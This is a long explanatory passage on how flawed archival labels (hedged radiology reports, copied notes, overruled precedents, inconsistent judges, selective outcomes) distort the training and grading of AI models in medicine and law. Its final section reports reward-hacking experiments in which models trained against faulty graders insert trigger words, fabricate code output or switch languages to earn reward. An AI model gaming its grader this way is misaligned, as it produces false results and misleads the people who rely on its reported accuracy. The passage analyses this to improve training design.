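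Some developers still count hedged findings as positive. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) does so for its main results, which gives its test set 144 cases of atelectasis, compared with 88 under a stricter rule that the study also reports. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the count falls from 45 to 20 under the stricter rule, so radiologists had hedged in more than half of the "positive" cases.

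Rabaey and colleagues replace the uncertain label with a probability. They had four language models choose the sentence that expressed more certainty from each of many pairs, then used a rating system from competitive gaming to rank 42 common phrases. Two radiologists set the scale by assigning probabilities to sentences containing the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked phrases. "Less likely" averaged 0.170 and "most likely" 0.839. The method then placed each of the 2,066 tentative findings on this scale, using the whole sentence. Six doctors agreed with the ranking on 78 per cent of the phrase pairs they judged.

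A probability keeps much more of the radiologist's meaning than a choice between 0 and 1. But it reflects how certain the wording sounds, not how often the condition turned out to be present. The phrase "cannot be excluded" gets the same number whether the radiologist wrote it out of caution or because of a faint shadow.

### Telling informative hedges from defensive ones

A hedge is informative if it helps a reader predict what the patient has. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pleural effusion. Two radiologists each read all 1,000 X-rays, and each writes "effusion cannot be excluded" in 100 reports.

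| | Effusion present when the phrase appears | Effusion present when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 900 (7.8%) |
| Second radiologist | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

The first radiologist's phrase should make a reader take an effusion more seriously. A training label of 0.3 would be about right for it, while labelling it positive would be wrong 70 per cent of the time. The second radiologist uses the phrase regardless of the image, so a reader learns nothing from it and the developer could delete it.

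*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 983 CT reports from one hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. Appendicitis was present in 0.8 per cent of patients with a negative report, 35.5 per cent with a hedged one and 95.2 per cent with a positive one.

These results also show a limit of the simple test. Of all the patients, 40 per cent had appendicitis, and a hedged report barely changed those odds. But the radiologists were nearly always right when they gave a definite answer, and they hedged mostly over borderline scans. After a review of the wording, the median diameter of the appendix was 8 mm in the hedged group, compared with 6 mm in the negative group and 12 mm in the positive group. It is useful for a surgeon to know that a scan is unclear. A developer therefore needs to check whether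 the hedge depends on the image as well as how often the disease is present. One way is to have a second radiologist read the same images without the reports and see whether they are unsure about the same cases.

The review found some hedges that were probably unnecessary. Two radiologists reread the 152 hedged reports without the images, judged how certain the original writer had been, and moved 33 reports to the negative group. By subtraction, 1 of those 33 patients had appendicitis, compared with 53 of the 119 whose reports remained hedged. One of the 33 reports described a 7 mm appendix and concluded that appendicitis "cannot be excluded". It isn't clear from the study whether the writers were protecting themselves or were just imprecise, but either way, a model trained on those conclusions would learn to express more doubt than the rest of the report supported.

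Outcome data can mislead if the hedge affects who gets further tests. With follow-up rates as different as the 75 and 2 per cent in the cyst survey, doctors would find more disease after hedged reports even if radiologists had added the hedges at random. The comparison is fairer when every patient had the second test regardless of the report's wording, or when researchers follow up a random sample from each group.

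The developer also needs separate rates for different conditions and writers. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) found that the match between radiologists' wording and the presence of disease varied considerably by condition and radiologist. Zewe, in *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, writes that radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection. The underconfidence fits the CheXpert result, in which treating atelectasis as present when the report hedged worked best.

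A confident tone is a poor substitute for outcome data. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays, 23.0 per cent of the readings were confident but disagreed with the original report, and 22.7 per cent were uncertain but agreed with it.

### Whether trained models hedge too much

Chen and colleagues come closest to direct evidence. They counted hedging phrases in radiologists' reports and in the output of their chest X-ray model at different stages of training.

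| Source of text | "Appears" per 1,000 words | "Suggestive of" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| Model after supervised fine-tuning | 4.34 | 2.17 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 8.11 | 4.74 |
| Same, without the reward for re-examining the image | 6.65 | 2.77 |

The model used "appears" four times as often as the radiologists did, and "suggestive of" almost ten times as often. But Chen and colleagues had deliberately taught it to hedge. They wanted the model to look again at part of the image whenever it was unsure, so they had a language model rewrite sentences in about 1,300 of the training examples to include a phrase from a fixed list, which contained both phrases in the table.

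The reward probably encouraged the habit further. One part of it was zero if the model never re-examined the image and positive if it looked again at a region that fitted its description. In the training examples, a hedge came just before each second look, so hedging was a step towards that reward. Removing this part of the reward made both phrases less common, but they remained more common than before reinforcement learning.

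The experiment shows that training can amplify hedging from the reference texts, but not that a model trained on ordinary reports would hedge too much. Training on ordinary reports could increase or reduce hedging. As in the earlier calculation with "clinical correlation is recommended", a similarity grader could add a common but empty hedge to every report while removing a rarer one that warned of a real problem.

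### Copied notes and billing text

Much of the text in clinicians' notes was not written for the visit being recorded. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1 per cent of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplication came from the same author's notes and half from other people's. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that, in 2018 notes from another medical centre, clinicians typed an average of 29.4 per cent of the text directly, while 14.7 per cent was copied and 55.9 per cent came from templates.

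Copying text from earlier notes can be sensible, since a patient's history doesn't change between visits, but it also repeats outdated statements. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) cites a hospital audit in which 92.7 per cent of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied text and 58 per cent of the copied notes contained errors.

If a doctor writes "day 2 of antibiotics" and copies it into the next four daily notes, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on that sentence five times, although it was true only once. When the model is given yesterday's note and has to write today's, a grader that measures similarity to the reference note also rewards copying. So much of the reference repeats earlier text that the model can score well while saying little about what has changed.

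None of these studies measures how much of the text is there for billing. Clinicians also use templates and copying to save time, and a normal examination in a template may serve both purposes. A model trained on such notes would presumably learn to include the template's findings. It could then generate a note that records a normal heart examination when the clinician never listened to the heart.

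### Stigmatizing language

Clinical notes can also contain judgmental wording about patients, such as "drug addict", "non-compliant" or "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness). *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 42.8 to 59.1 per cent of admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. The label "non-compliant" leaves out why a patient stopped taking a medicine, such as its cost or side effects.

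Clinicians can copy stigmatizing terms forward like other text, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (2026) points out, and some terms are built into templates. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (2026), which covers 93,107 notes from a large public health system, describes a pilot that is replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in frequently used templates. Until it is changed, a template can put the same term into thousands of records, and each copy would become another training example of how clinicians write.

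*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026) warns that AI-generated notes reflect the biases of the human texts behind them. This is likely, because supervised fine-tuning treats a stigmatizing term like any other word. But the paper is about detecting such language, and it takes this claim as a premise. Researchers could test the claim directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the original notes and another on the same notes with neutral terms in place of stigmatizing ones, then counting the stigmatizing terms each copy uses when writing about the same new patients.

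## Wrong findings and disputed decisions recorded as correct

An archived record can be wrong even if it is clearly worded and follows no local convention. A radiologist may overlook a fracture, or a legal database may list an overruled judgment as valid. Someone can find the right answer by looking at the image again or reading the later judgment. The right answer is harder to determine when one judge refuses an asylum claim that a colleague in the same court would have granted. The archive then contains only the decision of the judge who happened to hear the case.

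### Labels from reports and labels from images

Researchers can measure how often reports and images disagree by having one group of radiologists label the images and another label only the reports. Two studies, from 2019 and 2021, did this. They are old for this field and their labelling software is obsolete, but their main results compare human readers and so don't depend on that software.

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used 1,000 chest X-ray examinations, most with at least one abnormality in the report. In the last two columns of the table, the image readers' labels count as correct.

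| Finding | Cases on images | Cases in reports | Precision of reports | Recall of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 121 | 37 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

In 433 examinations, the two groups disagreed about whether anything was abnormal. Only the image readers found an abnormality in 239 of these, and only the report readers did in the other 194.

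When reports mentioned a device, they were almost always right, but they omitted more than half of the visible devices. Consolidation mainly had the opposite problem, as the image readers agreed with only about a third of the reported cases. Labels were worst for enlarged hearts, with reports mentioning only about 13 of the 121 cases that the image readers saw.

Two expert radiologists reviewed a selection of the disagreements. In the overwhelming majority, the report's writer had left out something that didn't affect the patient's treatment at the time, such as a catheter already in place, an unchanged finding or age-related wear in the spine. Other cases were borderline, and outright mistakes were rare. Olatunji and colleagues don't say how many disagreements had each cause, but the explanation fits the figures for devices, which are usually easy to see.

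Most of these reports were therefore adequate for the physician who ordered them, but a grader that treats any finding the report omits as absent penalises a model for describing a plainly visible catheter.

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, found similar disagreement in 500 examinations from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists labelled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote set the image's labels. Another radiologist labelled the impression section of each report. The average kappa for agreement between image and report labels, across eight common labels, was 0.31 if all hedged findings counted as disagreements and 0.43 if they all counted as agreements.

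Of the 151 enlarged hearts on the images, 101 were missing from the report labels. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. In other cases the radiologist mentioned it under findings but not in the impression, which was the only section the report reader saw.

Some of the disagreement came from the study's instructions. The report reader had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report of edema got no mark for the broader category "lung opacity", and the analysis counted the blank as a negative. Jain and colleagues suspect that this rule explains many of the 100 missing lung opacities. The average kappa therefore makes the archive look somewhat worse than it is.

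Conversely, the reports contained 65 pleural effusions and 49 cases of edema that most image readers did not see. The writers often had earlier X-rays and were describing a problem that was clearing up, with phrases such as "nearly resolved", so the report may be the better record in these cases. But some reports were wrong, including one that omitted a pleural effusion.

Jain and colleagues then trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict from a report what a radiologist would see on the image, using labels from a computer-vision model that had examined the images. Measured against the image readers' labels, VisualCheXbert's average F1 was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of the radiologist who labelled the reports. It can do this by learning which conditions tend to occur together, so that a report of one raises the probability of another that the writer didn't mention. This corrects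 common omissions on average, but it can't reveal that a particular radiologist overlooked a fracture if nothing in the text hints at one.

### A check from 2026

Radiologists still object to many of the labels that newer language models extract from reports. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, started with 13,735 examinations from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a registry of anonymised scans and reports. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller model matched them to 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then checked 1,000 examinations, with three radiologists for each. They saw the image and the suggested labels, but not the report, and chose "Agree all", "Agree mostly" or "Disagree".

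In 619 of the 1,000 cases, the majority did not fully agree with the labels, but the reports in those cases were not necessarily wrong. Wei and colleagues merged "Agree mostly" and "Disagree" because the radiologists had not used them consistently, so the 619 include cases in which the labels were plausible but a finding was faint. The language models may also have misread some reports.

The sample was also harder than average. Seventy per cent of the cases had two or more labels, and one doubtful label was enough to prevent full agreement. If radiologists accepted each label 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would fully accept only 51 per cent of cases with three labels.

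The radiologists also disagreed with one another. Kappa between an individual radiologist and the majority was 0.62, which overstates agreement because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority. Agreement was lowest for airspace opacity, at 0.48, and above 0.74 for most other findings. A single expert who relabelled the archive would therefore replace some of the original writer's errors with new ones, which is one reason to have several readers adjudicate the labels.

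### Overruled judgments that still look valid

A judgment in a legal archive can also become wrong years after the judge wrote it. In common-law countries such as the United States, courts follow earlier decisions in similar cases, known as precedents. A higher court can overrule a precedent, but the text of the old judgment stays the same. Lawyers therefore check old judgments in a citator, a service whose editors read later cases and flag those that overrule, criticise or limit earlier ones.

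In 2018, Paul Hellyer compared three US citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. His sample was 357 pairs of cases in which a later case cited an earlier one and at least one citator had marked the treatment as negative. According to Jotwell's review of the study, all three marked the treatment as negative in only 53 pairs. When Hellyer read the opinions himself, he found that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. The true rates could be higher, since the sample left out any negative treatment that all three had missed.

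Some of the errors were serious. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each citator gave at least one of them a milder label, and one citator did so for three of the four. Hellyer also found that such an error could spread to the labels for other cases.

Suppose a 1995 judgment allows a certain kind of claim and a higher court overrules it in 2015, but a citator records that the later court "distinguished" the old judgment, meaning it found that the old rule didn't apply to the different facts of the new case. If a developer uses this record as the reference for whether the 1995 judgment is still good law, a model that reads the 2015 opinion correctly and answers "no" gets a reward of 0, while a model that answers "yes" gets 1.

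The flag can also do harm if the developer uses it only to remove overruled cases from a training set. The 1995 judgment stays in, as do judgments from before 2015 that were right to apply the old rule at the time. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to state the outdated law. Hellyer did not train a model on the flags, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Language models could help check the flags. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's pairs, using his corrected labels as the reference. Each model received the passage in which the later case discusses the earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with five broad categories, at 79.1 per cent, and GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with a finer set of labels, at 67.7 per cent.

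These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the pairs belong to one category. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would be right for 156 of the 239 pairs, or 65 per cent. In the most important category, cases that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nine of 30. Newer models may well do better, since the paper's models were already dated in 2026. Demir and Canbaz also gave them only instructions and a few examples, with no training for the task.

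### Rewarding agreement with past judgments

An overruled precedent is at least a recognised error. Most archived judgments are still valid, but each records only what one court decided. Developers who use these judgments for reinforcement learning reward a model for reaching the same decision as the court.

In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 12,178 judgments of the Supreme Court of India to predict whether the court had accepted or rejected an appeal and to explain why. They then trained it further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO was adapted. A smaller legal model gave a reward of 1 for the verdict on record and 0 for the other one.

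The explanations got worse. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written explanation, fell from 0.50 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.19 after reinforcement learning. A second comparison in the paper shows a smaller drop, from 0.42 to 0.30. The trained model invented legal principles, precedents and facts. In one case it wrote that the court had upheld a right to privacy, which was not part of the judgment.

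The reward helps to explain this, because it did not penalise an invented precedent if the verdict matched. But the training also seems to have gone badly. Nigam and colleagues used the same method to train a model to summarise judgments. The reward was based partly on word overlap with the reference summary, yet overlap fell from 0.44 to 0.41. ReGal is therefore weak evidence against rewarding verdicts in general. The text scores also don't measure whether its predicted verdicts became more accurate.

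Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, had more success with Chinese criminal cases. Their model reads the facts of a case and works through four steps: the relevant facts, the articles of law, the charge and the sentence. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of this reasoning written by a larger model, followed by reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the reward's weight is on the answer's format and its match with the court's articles, charge and sentence. The rest is on completing all four steps and keeping them consistent.

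For the sentence, the reward is

exp(−*ξ* × |*Ŝ* − *S*| / *S*),

where *S* is the judge's sentence, *Ŝ* is the model's, and *ξ* sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. In their tests, Kang and colleagues set *ξ* to 3. If the judge gave 24 months and the model predicts 30, the error is a quarter of the sentence and the score is exp(−0.75), or 0.47.

This reward has an odd effect when judges differ. Suppose two judges hear the same kind of case equally often, and one always gives a 24-month sentence while the other always gives 36 months. The model can't predict which judge will hear a given case.

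| Model's prediction | Reward if the judge gave 24 months | Reward if the judge gave 36 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 30 months | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 36 months | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The model earns the highest reward by copying the more lenient judge and the lowest by choosing the midpoint. The formula divides the error by the actual sentence, so the same 12-month error reduces the reward less when the actual sentence is longer. The leniency results from how the reward measures error, not from a deliberate policy.

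Part of the consistency reward instead favours predictions close to the average. It fits a bell curve to past sentences for each charge and gives the most credit at the peak. If past sentences for a charge averaged 24 months with a standard deviation of 12, a prediction of 48 months would earn about 14 per cent of this part's maximum, even if the judge had given exactly 48 months. This part makes up only about 6 per cent of the total reward, but it favours the usual sentence over one that fits the facts of an unusual case.

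By its own measures, JPO worked well. These are the results for a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on recent Chinese cases:

| Training | Articles of law (F1) | Charge (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.295 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuning, then JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

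A model would get a sentence score of 0.536 if every prediction were off by 21 per cent, and 0.391 if every prediction were off by 31 per cent. The improvement also held on an older collection of cases that Kang and colleagues had not used for training. When they removed the consistency reward, the sentence score fell to 0.481, so keeping close to the courts' habits helped the model match individual sentences.

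The evidence about the quality of the reasoning is weaker. In a blind test, three legal experts rated the reasoning in 800 cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic measures (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72). But the larger model that wrote the training examples had been given the verdicts, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations may be rationalisations. The trained model also sometimes failed to change its answer when the researchers changed a decisive fact, and it did worse when it had to work out which of several defendants had done what.

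Every score in the table measures agreement with the courts. JPO's model predicts Chinese courts' sentences better than the fine-tuned model does, but this doesn't show that the sentences it predicts are fairer or more faithful to the law. Some researchers avoid this problem by not predicting sentences. In *GLARE*, Yang, Deng and Dou (2025) predict only charges and articles of law because of the "subjective nature" of sentencing.

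### Similar cases before different judges

Asylum cases show how much a decision can depend on who makes it. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges, as well as decisions by asylum officers and appeal bodies. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. At one regional asylum office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from zero to 68 per cent, depending on the officer.

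TRAC, a research group that publishes data on US immigration courts, points out that random assignment within a court should give every judge with enough cases a similar mix. The government says that it assigns cases randomly. If it does, the strength of the claims can't explain large gaps between judges' denial rates in the same court. These gaps have persisted in later data. Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which reprints a later TRAC report, gives denial rates in San Francisco that range from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent. That range covers applicants of all nationalities, so the Miami comparison is better for isolating differences between judges.

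The two Miami judges' grant rates in Colombian cases differed by 83 percentage points, so if both had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed in at least 83 per cent of them. A large share of a developer's references would therefore have been different if a clerk had assigned the cases differently.

It also makes accuracy a poor guide to legal reasoning. Suppose the two judges each decided half of a large set of comparable cases. A model that isn't given the judge's name and can't predict the decisions from the claims does best by predicting refusal every time, which is right in 53.5 per cent of cases. With the judge's name, the model can predict refusal for one judge and success for the other, and be right in 91.5 per cent of cases without using the content of the claims.

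Removing the judge's name may not be enough, because habitual phrases in the statement of facts could identify the judge. Other influences are harder to remove. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous work, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer. Some of the variation between lawyers may be legitimate, since a good lawyer finds better evidence, but a model given only the result can't separate the strength of the claim from its presentation.

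### How far a court's authority makes its answer correct

A radiologist's report of "pleural effusion" has no effect on whether there is fluid around the lung, but a court's order to pay damages creates a debt. If the highest court rules that a contract clause has a certain meaning, lawyers have to treat that as its meaning. On this view, past judgments are part of what makes an answer right, rather than imperfect evidence of it.

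*Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) gives this view some support by criticising the assumption that labels describing the facts are suitable for training a system to judge whether someone has broken a rule. A developer who wants a model to make such judgments needs examples of people making them, and court decisions are an obvious source.

The argument is strongest for the effect of a final judgment on the parties. It also works when the highest court has settled what a law means, but only until that court changes its interpretation. The Brussels court's reading of the pari passu clause led Peru to settle, but other courts didn't have to adopt it, so it would be a poor reference for what the clause means everywhere.

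A court's finding that a defendant was at the scene of a robbery can legally justify a prison sentence even if the defendant was somewhere else. A model that learns to weigh evidence from such findings of fact also learns from the mistaken ones.

A court's authority helps least with new cases that leave the judge a lot of discretion. The two Miami judges' decisions bound the applicants before them, but neither judge's record determines what the next applicant deserves, and the two records support opposite answers. A developer who treats both as correct is in effect training the model to learn how cases were assigned to judges.

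Whether past decisions are a good reference also depends on the model's purpose. A lawyer advising a client may want to know that a particular judge rejects 95 per cent of similar claims. The judge's past decisions, quirks included, are the right reference for that prediction. They are a much weaker reference for a model that drafts or recommends decisions, because the same quirks then affect people whose cases have yet to be heard.

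Legal systems allow appeals because judges make mistakes. A developer could favor decisions upheld on appeal, but people appeal only some cases. A wrong decision that the losing party could not afford to appeal looks the same in the archive as a correct one.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Another approach is to grade a decision by what happened afterwards. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, court records later show whether the defendant came back. But if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back. This is called the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

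Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants. A developer wants to compare a model's recommendations with the judges' past decisions.

| | Model would release | Model would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 500 defendants, of whom 50 missed court | 100 defendants, of whom 30 missed court |
| Judge detained | 200 defendants, result unknown | 200 defendants, result unknown |

The judges released 600 people, and 80 of them (13.3 per cent) missed court. The model would release 700. Fifty of these are known to have missed court, but the judges detained another 200, and anywhere from none to all of those might have missed court if released. The model's rate is therefore between 7.1 and 35.7 per cent.

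The 200 may have been more likely to miss court than the 500 whom both would release, because a judge may have detained some of them over something the data didn't record, such as a remark in the courtroom. If the 200 would have missed court at the same rate as the 500, one in ten, the model's overall rate would be 10 per cent, better than the judges'. If more than about 22 per cent of them would have missed court, the model would do worse than the judges.

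The comparison is easier where the model is stricter than the judges. The judges released 100 people whom the model would detain, so the records show whether each of them came to court, and 30 did not. As a graduate student, D'Amour met the same imbalance while advising a company that made small loans. The company could check whether a model was right to reject people who had received loans, but not whether it was right to accept people whom the loan officers had turned down.

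The problem gets worse if the developer fills in the missing results from the decision itself, for example by marking all 400 detained defendants as people who would have missed court. The model then loses reward for each of the 200 it would release, including any who would have appeared. Training teaches it to repeat the judges' caution, and the judges' decisions look correct in the data.

Medical and software archives both contain little follow-up evidence on what professionals left out or rejected. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, but doctors rarely order one for a spot that the radiologist didn't report. Developers find bugs in the changes they merged, but they don't learn how well the rejected changes would have worked.

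More data of the same kind won't fill the gap. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial, in which judges make some decisions with advice from an AI system and others without it. The trial can measure whether the advice improves the judges' decisions. It gives only a range of possible results for a system that would decide alone, though the range is narrower than past records usually allow.

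### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

Selective labels are less of a problem when researchers record the outcome for everyone, whatever an expert decided. In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions used one such outcome, patients' reports of knee pain, to test the standard grade for knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists assign the grade from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses something inside the knee.

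The team used data on 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Each participant had X-rays and filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee. The team trained a neural network on 25,049 observations to predict the patient's pain score, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. They tested it on 11,320 observations from other patients.

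In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on average. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 per cent of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43 per cent. The network's score also accounted for more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32 per cent, against 16 for the radiologist's grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30 per cent against 8).

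A network trained to predict pain should do so better than a grade designed to describe joint damage, so better predictions alone would not be surprising. A more serious worry is that the network inferred a patient's race from the X-ray and learned that Black patients report more pain. But it still predicted pain better than the grade within racial groups. The team also trained a version without any Black patients, which could not have learned a link between being Black and pain. This version still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

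This is good evidence that the X-rays contained signs of painful disease that the grade left out. The grade and the other features that radiologists usually score explained 73 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, so the network probably also used signs that radiologists don't usually score. The team couldn't identify them. The choice of score matters for treatment because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulation that replaced the grade with the network's score and classed the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11 to 22 per cent. The simulation doesn't show that the additional operations would relieve pain.

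When a network finds an unexplained pattern in these images, the pattern may be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label but has nothing to do with the disease. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) studied how easily networks learn shortcuts. Their models used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with what Dartmouth Health calls surprising accuracy. The pain study checked for some shortcuts, including differences between recruitment sites, but nobody can rule them all out without knowing which features the network used.

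Recorded outcomes can also be biased. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Even accurate cost records would be the wrong reference, because they measure how much care patients received rather than how much they needed.

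## What training does with flawed references

Some errors in the references only slow a model's training, while the model learns others and repeats them on new cases. The outcome depends mainly on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can detect.

### Random errors

Suppose a right output should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but the grader makes mistakes. Let *p* be the share of wrong outputs that it rewards (false positives) and *n* the share of right ones that it doesn't (false negatives). Wrong outputs then earn *p* on average, and right outputs earn 1 − *n*. One formula covers both:

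expected reward = *p* + (1 − *p* − *n*) × true reward.

If *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.3, a wrong output gets an average reward of 0.1 and a right one gets 0.7. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 under a perfect grader, so the training signal is weaker but still favors right outputs. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so the constant *p* cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

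In the simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), right outputs eventually take over if 1 − *p* − *n* is positive, and random errors affect only how long that takes. If it is zero, training has no direction. If it is negative, the grader rewards wrong outputs more often than right ones, and the wrong ones take over.

The delay can be considerable. Late in training with a perfect grader, taking ten times as many steps reduces the share of wrong outputs about a hundredfold. If the grader randomly rejects some right outputs, the same increase in steps reduces it only about tenfold.

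Developers stop training long before that, so random errors can still reduce accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors, including Rad and colleagues' experiments with a small coding model. The model scored 20.8 after training with correct rewards. When errors reduced the signal to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

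### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula assumes that *p* and *n* are the same for every case, but errors in archived records often break this assumption. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a small fracture, and radiologists left the fracture out of 40 of those 50 reports because it didn't affect treatment. The other 950 reports correctly mention no fracture. The grader gives 1 when the model agrees with the report on whether there is a fracture and 0 when it doesn't.

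| Cases | *p* | *n* | 1 − *p* − *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 950 without a fracture | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 with a small fracture | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The grader looks excellent over the whole archive, but when the X-ray shows a small fracture, it gives reports that mention the fracture 0.2 on average and reports that omit it 0.8. A model trained on these scores will learn to leave out small fractures, even if it can recognise them.

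Here the pattern is in the case, but it can also be in the model's own output, for instance when a grader rewards a particular phrase. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested random and systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Arithmetic is very different from radiology, but the right answer is always available, so they could add errors to the grader and still measure the model's true accuracy. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Both started at about 20 per cent correct and reached about 90 per cent with a perfect grader.

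| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of up to 50 per cent | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Right answers in a common mathematical format earn 0 | Slower improvement, as the models first dropped the format |
| Right answers in English earn 0 | Much slower improvement |
| Wrong answers close to the right one earn 1 | Stalled below the normal level |
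| Any answer containing "Certainly" earns 1 | Stalled below the normal level |
| Any answer containing "python" earns 1 | Collapsed to almost zero |

The models got around even the ban on English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A false negative of this kind still lets a model earn the reward by giving a right answer in another form, whereas a false positive lets it earn the reward without getting the sum right.

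### Why a trigger matters more than the error rate

The error rate at the start of training can be a poor guide to what follows. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of sums right, and 10 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong, contain a word that always earns a reward of 1. Then *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 0, so the signal is 0.9 and the grader looks good. But answers without the word earn only 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, every answer earns 1, *p* is 1 and the signal is 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

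This explains why accuracy stalls, but not why it ended so much lower with "python" than with "Certainly". According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, final accuracy was 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with a perfect grader. Egashira and colleagues read the outputs and found that with "Certainly", a model opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote some code, made up the output and gave that as the answer. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

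To predict such effects, the team calculated the *conditional advantage* of a phrase, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse. Rewarding a phrase with a negative value made accuracy collapse if the phrase was common at the start. Rewarding a common phrase with a positive value usually made accuracy stall. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before they did much harm.

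A grader's error rate can be a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. In one experiment, the team first had the grader accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. They then had it accept only those on one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward. The models did worse, probably because the errors now all pushed them in the same direction.

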